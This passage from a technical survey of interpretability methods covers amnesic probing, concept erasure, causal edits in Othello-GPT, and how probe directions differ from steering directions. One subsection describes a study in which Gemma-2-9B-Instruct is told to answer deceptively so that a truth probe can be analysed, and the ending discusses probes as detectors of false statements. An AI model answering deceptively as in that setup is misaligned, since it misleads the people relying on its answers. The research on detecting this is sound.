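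An artificial task gave the same result. The task was to determine whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter *c* into half of the strings at random. A probe could still detect the *c* with accuracy well above chance, though the accuracy was lower in smaller networks. Networks with spare capacity apparently retain some information that the task does not require.

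### Amnesic probing

To find out whether a trained model uses a property, one can remove it and measure what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with a version of BERT that has 12 layers and 768 activations per word fragment. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property and projected the activations h to Ph, where

P = I − W⁺W

W is the probe's weight matrix, with one row per class, and W⁺ is its pseudoinverse. Since WW⁺W = W, WPh is zero for every h, so this probe can no longer tell the classes apart. If W has a single row, applying P is the same as ablating one direction.

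A new probe can usually still find the property along other directions. Elazar and colleagues therefore kept training new probes and projecting until a new probe did at most one point better than always guessing the most common class. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They then had the model predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

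The table shows results for the last layer on unmasked text, where BERT's input includes the word it has to predict. BERT's normal accuracy in this setting is 94%.

| Property | Most common class (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed (%) | Word accuracy, property removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (41 classes) | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
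| Part of speech, fine (45 classes) | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse (12 classes) | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity (19 classes) | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The result for grammatical relations is not very informative, because removing 738 random directions from a 768-entry vector is nearly as destructive. The result for coarse parts of speech is more convincing. When Elazar and colleagues repeated that test with masked words, accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions and from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final", as one would expect if it had lost information about parts of speech.

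Elazar and colleagues also reported that probe accuracy did not predict the effect of removal. Across the six properties, the rank correlation was between -0.1 and 0.1. But raw accuracy overstates how well the named-entity probe does, since its 93.5% is only 7.4 points better than always guessing the most common class. When each probe is scored by its margin over that baseline, the rank correlation with the drop in word accuracy is 0.77. With only six properties, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so we cannot tell from these data whether the two are related.

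Phrase boundaries are better evidence that decoded information can go unused. Probes identified them about 25 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the most common label, yet removing them from the last layer slightly improved word prediction. The information may be left over from earlier layers. When words were masked, removing phrase boundaries harmed prediction most in layers 5 to 7.

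The layer where a property is easiest to decode can differ from the layer where removing it does the most harm. For masked words, probes decoded coarse parts of speech best towards the end of the network, but removing this information did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12.

Something similar can happen over the course of training. In their study of Pythia checkpoints, Wang and colleagues measured how sensitive the loss is to the directions a probe uses. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, and U a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the probe's k directions. The measure starts from the share

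Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖²

and compares it with k/d, the share expected for random directions in d dimensions. They then subtract the result for a control task. In the third layer of Pythia-1B, this sensitivity peaked early for parts of speech and then declined, while the property stayed decodable. The measure removes nothing, so it does no damage, but it describes only the effect of very small changes.

### Damage to correlated features

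When removing a feature lowers accuracy, the drop may come from losing other information along with it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can rely on a correlated feature even when it could be perfectly accurate without it.

Suppose a layer holds two numbers, c for a concept and t for the network's task. The network outputs the sign of t and ignores c. The probe's training data contain four kinds of point (c, t):

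- (1, 1) and (3, −1), which have the concept
- (−1, −1) and (−3, 1), which lack it

A probe that uses only c makes no errors, and the nearest points are 1 unit from its boundary. A probe that weights c and t equally also makes no errors, but all four points are √2, or about 1.41, units from its boundary. Amnesic probing used support vector machines as probes, which favour the boundary with the widest margin, so such a probe would include t.

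Projecting away the direction (1, 1) turns (c, t) into ((c − t)/2, (t − c)/2). The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both map to (0, 0), so the network can no longer distinguish them. Its accuracy falls even though it never used c, and an investigator would wrongly conclude that it relied on the concept.

Kumar and colleagues checked this on real text with classifiers that had no reason to use the concept, because its value was the same in every training example. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". Removing the concept should have had no effect, but repeated projection reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for removal. With two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

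Stopping early did not solve the problem. In a test with synthetic text, the first few projections mixed the two kinds of feature and made the classifier depend on a concept it had not used before.

The random control in amnesic probing does not rule out this kind of damage, because removing random directions does not target correlated features. In a second, more direct control, Elazar and colleagues attached a code for the correct class to each altered vector and retrained the output layer. Word accuracy recovered fully for coarse parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations must have destroyed other information too. Full recovery is weaker evidence that nothing else was lost, because retraining alone raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

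### A smaller cut

INLP often removes far more than it has to. As in the test on kinds of reasoning, a linear probe can only guess when all classes have the same average activation. *LEACE* (2023) proves that the converse also holds, so an eraser has to make the averages equal and need do nothing more. The paper's method, least-squares concept erasure, does so with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. For two classes, its formula simplifies to

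r(h) = h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)] δ

where μ is the average activation vector, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and δ is the mean difference between the classes. The average amount subtracted from one class exceeds that from the other by exactly δ, so the two averages become equal.

To erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a probe could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one. The choice of erasure method also changed which layer seemed to matter most. On unmasked text, LEACE had a mild effect on word prediction before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11, while INLP had its largest effect at layer 6. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect at layer 11 for unmasked words, after comparing each removal with the random control.

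LEACE changes representations little enough that it can be applied at every layer in turn. Doing this for parts of speech raised the loss of the language model LLaMA-7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older linear eraser, SAL, raised it to 3.24. Both erasers target the same linear information, so a large part of SAL's effect was probably unintended damage to other information.

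Even LEACE may damage more than its target when it acts on every layer. Using it to erase part-of-speech information raised Pythia-12B's loss from 0.62 to 3.20, above the 2.66 it would get by predicting from token frequencies alone. Losing part-of-speech information should not by itself make a model worse than one that ignores context.

LEACE does not fully answer Kumar and colleagues' objection either. Every activation must have the same average in each class, so any eraser that meets this condition must change t if t is correlated with the concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a variant, SPLINCE, that preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label.

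Linear removal can also leave nonlinear traces of a label. In the example of agreeing signs, both classes already have the same average, so LEACE would change nothing and a nonlinear probe could still recover the label. A network's later layers are nonlinear too, so they could also recover it. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. A removal with no effect is therefore more informative at the last layer, where little computation remains that could decode such traces.

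### Testing the edit itself

One can also check an edit before interpreting the model's response. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) did this with validation probes, trained on separate data and not used for the edits. BERT had to fill in the verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The verb must agree in number with the subject, "boy", not the nearer noun, "keys". An edit should therefore change the subject's number and leave the other noun's number unchanged.

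Completeness measures how close the edit brings the validation probe's output to its target. When the edit turns singular into plural, the target is 100% plural. When it removes number altogether, the target is 50% for each. Selectivity here measures how little the edit changes the probe's output for the other noun, and has nothing to do with Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and reliability is their harmonic mean, 2CS / (C + S). These are the scores for the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

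| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes number | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Switches number, using linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches number, using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP, but moves each vector across the probes' boundaries instead of onto them. It was the most reliable method in layers 10 to 12, while edits based on nonlinear probes did better in layers 1 to 9. More reliable edits tended to change BERT's choice of verb more often. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) used the same measures to compare AlterRep, gradient-based edits and a new method in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M.

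INLP and RLACE may have removed all the information they targeted, despite their low completeness. If a validation probe gave every erased vector a 90% chance of being singular, completeness would be only 0.2, even though the probe could no longer distinguish singular from plural. Canby and colleagues acknowledge that no real sentence has a subject without grammatical number, so the erased vectors resemble nothing in the probe's training data. They see this as a reason to switch a property to another value instead of removing it.

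Switching has a further advantage if one can work out beforehand what the model should then do, as one can from the rules of a board game.

### The board in Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board. Each move places a disc that traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played in each game and did not include the board, the rules or the colours of the discs.

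The model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 26.7% for an untrained copy of the model. Probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7% at layer 7, while their error on the untrained copy stayed above 25%. They concluded that the model represents the board, but not linearly.

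To test whether the model uses this board, they changed one square at a time, for example turning a white disc on E6 black. They adjusted the activation vector x by gradient descent on the nonlinear probe's loss:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′) / ∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's prediction, B′ is the board with the changed square, L is the cross-entropy between them, and α is the step size. They edited the activations for the latest move at layer 4 and every later layer, because later layers also use activations that still reflect the old board.

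If N moves are legal on the edited board, the model's top N predictions should be exactly those moves. Li and colleagues counted both the wrong moves among these predictions and the legal moves missing from them. Editing reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. The edits worked even for boards that cannot arise in a real game, reducing the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

This is stronger evidence of use than a drop in accuracy after removing information, because almost any damage to a model can lower its accuracy but is very unlikely to produce the correct legal moves for a board that the model's input never described.

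The edits can also be used to map which squares matter for a prediction. Li and colleagues changed each square in turn and coloured it by how much the probability of the model's top move fell. Unlike a similarity map, the resulting map shows the effects of interventions. For the model trained on random games, it highlighted almost exactly the squares that made the move legal.

### "Black" or "mine"

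Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same model but labelled discs "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. A disc was "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The table gives the lowest error at any layer.

| Probe | Labels | Error in Li and colleagues | Error in Nanda and colleagues |
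|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | – | 0.4% |

The original linear probe failed for the same reason as in the example of agreeing signs. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let s be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m and s agree, so a linear probe cannot recover its colour even from a layer that contains both m and s.

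The size of the error fits this explanation. About half the squares are occupied in an average position, so a probe that identified every empty square correctly but assigned disc colours at random would misclassify about 25% of squares.

"Mine" and "yours" are probably more useful to the model because whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the opponent, so the model can use one calculation for both players. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that draw on only one player's earlier moves at a time, alternating between the two players.

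Li and colleagues used correct labels, and the activations contained the information, but the model represented it as a different variable. The low accuracy of their linear probes therefore showed only that colour was not linearly decodable across all positions. A linear probe for colour would probably have worked on black's turns alone, when every black disc is also "mine". It is worth splitting the data by other variables that might combine with a property before concluding that a network represents that property nonlinearly.

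The first successful edits could not reveal the difference either. The player to move is fixed in any given position, so turning a white disc black is the same edit as switching it between "mine" and "yours". An intervention can therefore show that a network uses some variable without showing which of several descriptions fits it best.

Nanda and colleagues' edits were a stricter test of the new labels, because the same vector for a square had to work on both players' turns. They replaced the gradient steps with a single addition, x′ = x + αv, where v is the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square. How such directions differ from the best directions for changing an output is a question for truth and birth-year probes. In Othello-GPT, the probe's own directions worked well:

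| Edit | No edit | Gradient steps on a nonlinear probe | Adding a linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a disc's owner (errors per position) | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erasing a disc (errors per position) | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Besides "mine" and "yours", a linear probe could identify which discs the latest move had flipped. Subtracting the probe's direction for a flipped disc lowered the errors per position from 1.69 to 0.49. This label overlaps with "mine" and "yours" because a flipped disc has just changed owner.

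### Later tests of the board

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report recovering the board layout without supervision with up to 99% accuracy, and that the models' board features were very similar. They consider this much stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier work. Their results show that the finding is not limited to one small transformer. But high accuracy and similar features are evidence about what the models represent. Showing that each model uses its board would require edits like those made to Othello-GPT.

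Even in Othello-GPT, the board does not explain every prediction. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes got all 64 squares right with the earliest layer at which the model's own output step would give the correct legal moves. If the model always computed the moves from the complete board, the probes should get the board right at an earlier layer. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared before the complete board, and more often towards the end. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the model's representation of the board in endgame positions still changed the predictions as intended, with only 0.11 errors per position, so the model may be combining the board with such a rule.

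## Truth and birth-year probes: the best reading direction and the one the model uses

In Othello-GPT, adding a probe's direction to the activations changed the model's representation of the board as intended. In other models, adding a probe's direction often has much less effect, even when the model uses the concept. To predict a label well, a probe has to cancel noise, which can require large weights on activations that have little to do with the label.

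### Reading weights and signal patterns

Brain researchers often train linear classifiers on recordings from many sensors, and some have taken a large weight as a sign that the place under the sensor is involved in the task. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed why this can be wrong. Suppose one sensor records a brain signal s plus the heartbeat d, and another records only the heartbeat:

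x1 = s + d, x2 = d

The best way to recover s is to compute x1 − x2, so the weights are (1, −1). The weight on x2 is as large in magnitude as the weight on x1, even though x2 records only the heartbeat. But when s rises by 1, x1 rises by 1 and x2 stays the same, so the signal's pattern is (1, 0).

A classifier can even give the larger weight to a channel that carries no information about the class. In another of their examples, the two classes average +1.5 and −1.5 on one channel and both average 0 on the other, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Using both channels instead of only the first raises the correlation between the score and the class from 0.83 to 0.92.

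Haufe and colleagues derived a formula that converts reading weights into a signal pattern. For a probe with weights w, and activations h with covariance matrix Σ_h, the pattern is

a = Σ_h w / Var(w·h)

Each entry of a is the covariance between one activation and the probe's score, divided by the variance of the score. The linear discriminant is the best classifier when both classes have Gaussian noise with the same covariance. Its pattern is proportional to the difference between the class means, which can be computed without training a probe.

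They checked the formula on simulated recordings from 64 channels, for which they knew the true pattern. The weights of a classifier trained without a penalty had a correlation of only 0.44 with that pattern, while the converted patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99.

The formula also works in the earlier example with two numbers, where h1 and h2 both equal the label y plus noise, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The best probe has weights (1, 100). The covariance matrix of the activations has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1.01), so

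Σ_h w = (2 × 1 + 1 × 100, 1 × 1 + 1.01 × 100) = (102, 102)

The pattern therefore points along (1, 1), as the mean difference does.

The network in that example uses only h1, so steering along the probe's direction had almost no effect. A push of length 2 in that direction moves h1 by 0.02, while a push of the same length along the mean difference moves it by 1.41 and raises the share of y = −1 inputs for which the network outputs +1 from 16% to 66%.

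A push of length 2 on h1 alone would raise the share to 84%, so the mean difference is not the best steering direction here either. The signal pattern shows where the label appears in the activations, including in h2, which the rest of the network does not use. Converting a probe's weights into a pattern therefore corrects for the noise but does not show which parts of the pattern the network uses.

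### Early evidence from truth probes

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared the two kinds of direction in LLaMA-2 models. They trained probes on simple true and false statements, for example about which country a city is in. Then, while the model judged whether translations of Spanish words were correct, they pushed its activations along each probe's direction to make it label false statements TRUE and true ones FALSE. On their scale, 0 means the push had no effect, and 1 means the model treated false statements as it normally treats true ones, or the reverse.

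| Model and direction (from statements about cities) | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters, logistic probe | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 13 billion parameters, mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 70 billion parameters, logistic probe | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| 70 billion parameters, mean difference | 0.58 | 0.89 |

The mean difference was far more effective in the smaller model, although both kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the larger model, neither direction was clearly better.

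Marks and Tegmark attribute the difference to interference between features. Suppose the directions for truth and another feature are not perpendicular, and the other feature varies among the statements. A logistic probe then tilts away from the other feature's direction, which keeps that feature from affecting the score. The mean difference stays on the truth direction if the other feature is equally common among true and false statements.

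Part of the advantage may come from the length of the push. Marks and Tegmark scaled each push so that the probe would give the average false statement the same score as the average true one. Under this rule, the push along the mean difference is the whole vector from one average to the other, while the push along any other direction is that vector's projection onto the direction, which is shorter. In the example with two numbers, the push would have length 2.83 along the mean difference and 2.02 along the probe's direction. A fair comparison has to control for how strongly each push disturbs the model.

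### From the probe to the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, made such a comparison, and included directions between the two extremes. With δ as the mean difference and Σ as the covariance of the activations within a class, averaged over the classes, they used the directions

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ δ

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. When λ is close to zero and Σ has an inverse, this is the linear discriminant, which corrects fully for noise. As λ grows, the correction weakens and the direction approaches δ. Sadeghi and Becker measure λ in multiples of τ, the average variance per dimension within a class.

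In the example with two numbers, Σ has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so τ is 0.505. The next table shows how well y can be read along each direction, and how a push of length 2 along that direction affects inputs with y = −1.

| λ | Direction | Probe accuracy | Change in h1 | Network outputs +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 100) | almost 100% | 0.02 | 16% |
| τ | (1, 2.9) | 99.99% | 0.65 | 36% |
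| 10τ | (1, 1.2) | 98.5% | 1.28 | 61% |
| Infinite (mean difference) | (1, 1) | 97.7% | 1.41 | 66% |

Giving up a little accuracy makes the direction much better for steering. Two numbers are not enough to tell whether real models behave this way, so Sadeghi and Becker tested three models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They computed truthfulness directions from the answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit false answers from people and models, and sentiment directions from 2,000 Yelp reviews.

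They judged each direction as a probe by its AUROC on held-out data, which is the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. To judge steering towards truthfulness, they measured how much a push along the direction raised the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they measured how much the push favoured words such as "great" over words such as "terrible" after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

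A direction could win just by disturbing the model more, so all directions were compared at the same side effect. The side effect was the average change in the model's next-word predictions after 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which shows how much two probability distributions differ.

The table gives the results for a layer a little before the middle of each model. A range means the data did not clearly separate the best value of λ from its neighbours. The last two columns show the steering effect of the direction at λ = τ as a share of the mean difference's effect. "Matched" refers to a repeat in which the probing and steering texts had the same form.

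| Concept and model | Best λ for probing | Best λ for steering | Steering at τ | Steering at τ, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 100% | 54% |

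The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked better with larger values of λ in every row, and again with matched texts. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten layers in each model. Steering worked better with directions nearer the mean difference in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, and in 55 of those the best ranges for probing and steering did not overlap. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer the model.

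The exact best direction for steering is much less certain. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better than the mean difference in the main test. With matched texts, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. The 130% figure for Gemma's truthfulness also reflects a weaker mean difference more than a better probe. Removing an instruction from the prompt cut the mean difference's effect to about a third, which made the other directions look better by comparison.

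Simple geometry explains most of the pattern. Assume that a push affects the concept only through its component along the mean difference. Directions near the probe end had a cosine similarity of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the limit on side effects allowed pushes along them to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as long. With a cosine of 0.25 and a push 1.5 times as long, one would expect

0.25 × 1.5 ≈ 38%

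of the mean difference's effect. Across all 14 directions, such predictions had a correlation of 0.91 to 1.00 with the measured effects. They were too low for Gemma and for some sentiment directions, so components perpendicular to the mean difference can also contribute to steering.

The gap between reading and steering also depends on the concept. Sadeghi and Becker computed a third set of directions to separate factual questions a model answered correctly at least once in six attempts from those it never did. Pushing towards "unknown" made the models say "I don't know" more often. On questions where a model's wrong answers varied from one attempt to the next, the probe's direction was 73% to 100% as effective as the mean difference.

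Reading directions also carried over between models more reliably than steering directions. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the models' activations on neutral text and used them to transfer the directions for truthfulness and sentiment. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probes. Transferred mean-difference directions kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Some of that loss may come from the maps, which fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text.

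Holding the side effect fixed is a clear improvement on earlier comparisons, but a limit measured on neutral sentences does not guarantee equal disturbance on the task. Sadeghi and Becker also calculated their probes from a formula instead of training them, and a trained probe may point in a different direction, depending on the penalty used in training.

### How a penalty turns the probe

Haufe and colleagues warned that regularisation does not make a classifier's weights interpretable. In their simulation, a penalty on squared weights raised the weights' correlation with the true pattern from 0.44 to 0.76, still well below that of the converted patterns. Emneby and colleagues derived a formula that shows why the penalty moves the weights towards the pattern.

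Consider a regression probe that predicts a number f, such as a birth year, from n examples, with all variables shifted to have an average of zero. Describe the activations by their principal components, which are uncorrelated with one another. The probe's error then splits into a separate problem for each component. If z_j is the value of a component for example j, its weight w minimises

Σ (w z_j − f_j)² + λw²

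Setting the derivative to zero gives

Σ z_j (w z_j − f_j) + λw = 0

Solving for w and dividing the top and bottom by n gives

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

where the covariance is between the component and the target, and the variance is that of the component. Without a penalty, λ is zero, and a small covariance divided by an even smaller variance can produce a large weight.

Sampling noise alone can cause this. Take a component that is unrelated to the target and has a standard deviation of 0.01, a target with a variance of 1, and 8,000 examples. The covariance in the sample will typically be about

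0.01 × 1 / √8,000 ≈ 0.00011

Dividing by the variance, 0.0001, gives a weight of about 1.1. With λ = 10,000, the divisor becomes 0.0001 + 1.25, and the weight falls to about 0.00009.

By contrast, a component with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target has a covariance of 1 with it, so its weight is 1/4 = 0.25 without the penalty and 1/5.25 ≈ 0.19 with it. Without the penalty, the probe weights the noise more than four times as heavily as the real signal. The penalty removes nearly all of the noise's weight but only about a quarter of the signal's.

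This is the same kind of adjustment that Sadeghi and Becker studied. As λ grows, differences in variance matter less, and the weights become proportional to the covariances with the target. For a two-class label, the vector of covariances points along the difference between the class means.

### Birth years in Llama-2-7B

Emneby and colleagues tested the effect with 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", which Llama-2-7B completes with the digit for the decade. They trained probes to predict the person's birth year from the layer 8 activations at the last part of the name. To test a direction, they replaced the component of one person's activation along that direction with the component from a second person's. If the model uses the direction for birth years, its prediction should move to the second person's decade. The steering error is the average squared distance between the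 prediction and that decade.

They also used gradient descent to optimize a direction for these swaps, without training it to predict birth years. This method, called distributed alignment search, shows how well the swaps can work with a single direction.

| Direction | Probe error | Steering error | Variance along the direction | Angle to the direction trained on swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
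| Probe with λ = 10,000 | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Trained on swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The unpenalised probe had the lowest probe error, but its steering error of 13.7 was the same as with no intervention. The penalised probe cut the steering error almost in half and came close to the direction trained on swaps.

The penalised probe largely ignored the top principal component, whose variance was 25,570, so it was not simply choosing the directions with the most variance. A penalty can also be too strong, since the steering error rose again at larger λ.

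The probe errors in the table come from the probes' own training data, which flatters the unpenalised probe. In a separate test on held-out people, its error rose from 0.05 on the training set to 0.38, while the penalised probe's error hardly changed, from 0.27 to 0.28. Overfitting can account for this. With 4,096 activations and 6,400 training examples, the usual formulas for unpenalised regression predict that the held-out error will exceed the training error by a factor of about

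(6,400 / (6,400 − 4,096))² ≈ 7.7

The observed factor was 7.6. So on new people, the penalised probe was better at both decoding and steering, and an ordinary held-out test would have been enough to reject the other probe.

The small transformer in the same paper provides stronger evidence, because its unpenalised probe is accurate on held-out sequences. The model predicts symbols from a random process with three hidden states, and the probes estimate how likely each state is, given the symbols so far. On held-out sequences, the unpenalised probe's error was 0.0004, against 0.005 for the penalised probe that steered best. But when Emneby and colleagues fitted the probes to all possible sequences of up to eight symbols, steering with the unpenalised probe left an error of 0.21, about a hundred times the penalised probe's 0.002. A single direction with almost no variance held 91.5% of the unpenalised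 probe's squared weight. Sampling noise cannot explain this, since the data included every sequence. They do not explain why such directions covary with the target.

The swap test in Llama-2-7B puts directions with little variance at a disadvantage, because swapping values between people changes the activations less along them. The typical swap was about 13 times smaller for the unpenalised probe than for the penalised one. Swapping keeps the activations realistic, but the test did not compare changes of equal size. Larger changes along the unpenalised direction would probably not have helped much, because it is nearly perpendicular to the direction trained on swaps.

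Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by its effect in interventions instead of by probe accuracy. This method uses some causal evidence, but only to choose among about a dozen probes, each fitted for decoding. Their derivation covers regression on numerical targets, and they leave logistic probes to future work.

### Splitting a truth probe into features

A direction that steers well may still combine features the model uses with features it does not. Tiwari and colleagues examined the makeup of one such direction, a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer deceptively and had it respond True or False to true and false statements. They computed the truth direction by regressing the activations on the labels, so it resembles a signal pattern more than a set of reading weights. Removing the whole direction at layer 20 flipped 18.1% of the answers.

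They used an SAE with 16,384 features to break the activations into parts. If feature i has strength f_i and direction d_i, the probe's score is approximately

w·h ≈ Σ f_i (w·d_i)

One ranking of the features used the size of w·d_i, which measures how closely a feature's direction aligns with the probe. The other used gradients to estimate how much a small change in each feature would affect how likely the model is to output True rather than False. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common. Random rankings would share fewer than one on average, so the two rankings are weakly related.

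Tiwari and colleagues then removed features that ranked high in both rankings. Removing 54 of these shared features flipped 27% of the answers. They report 6% for features that ranked high only in the probe's ranking and 1% for random features, but do not make clear whether those sets also had 54 features. When they repeated the test five times with 23 features in every set, the figures were 10.5% for shared features, 5.9% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones. They also ranked the features on half of the statements and removed 28 at a time on the other half. The gap was smaller there, with 12.2% of answers flipped for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features. Removing shared features flipped more answers in every version of the test, but removing probe-only features also flipped some.

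Another comparison, with 16 features in every set, shows what the probe's ranking misses.

| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the probe, combined with feature strength | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Alignment with the probe only | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Gradient only | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

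Tiwari and colleagues used the probe itself to find the most effective set, by looking for a small group of features whose contributions f_i (w·d_i) add up to nearly the probe's whole score. A feature can align closely with the probe and still contribute almost nothing because it is rarely active. Ranking by w·d_i alone ignores this activity, much as reading a classifier's weights ignores how strongly each sensor records the signal. The result is therefore evidence against interpreting weights in isolation, but not against using probes to find influential features.

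A logistic probe would have made the ranking depend on the penalty as well. Tiwari and colleagues trained several on the same activations, and all had training accuracy between 98% and 100%. The probe without a penalty shared about 23 of its top 30 features with a mildly penalised one, but only about 4 with the most strongly penalised one. Probes with nearly identical accuracy can therefore produce almost entirely different lists of "truth features". Tiwari and colleagues chose the regression direction for their main analysis because it has no penalty to set.

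The SAE is a further source of uncertainty. Its reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the original activations and a normalised squared error of 0.21, so the unreconstructed part was about 46% (√0.21) as long as the activation itself. Removing the 16 shared features took away only 5.7% of the activation's length. Because the researchers subtracted features from the original activations, the unreconstructed part stayed in place, and later layers could still use any truth information in it. If removing a set of features has little effect, the SAE may have captured the relevant information poorly.

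It is also unclear what the shared features represent. In one test on 800 statements, removing 16 of these features changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True. The model had originally answered True 710 times, so 12% of its True answers changed, compared with 4% of its False ones. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features might represent the truth of the statement, or they might just favour the answer "True". Repeating the test with the answer words swapped, or with a different pair of words, would help distinguish these possibilities. All of these results come from one model, one layer and one SAE.

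### When a correlation is enough

Haufe and colleagues contrast a brain–computer interface with brain surgery. An interface that lets a paralysed patient communicate has to decode brain activity accurately, and it doesn't matter if some of its weights only cancel noise. A surgeon who must avoid damaging a function needs to know where that function is, and relying on the same weights could lead to a cut in the wrong place.

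Like the interface, a detector for false statements can read a number that the model does not use, such as h2, as long as that number stays correlated with the truth on the inputs where people use the detector. The main risk is that this correlation changes.

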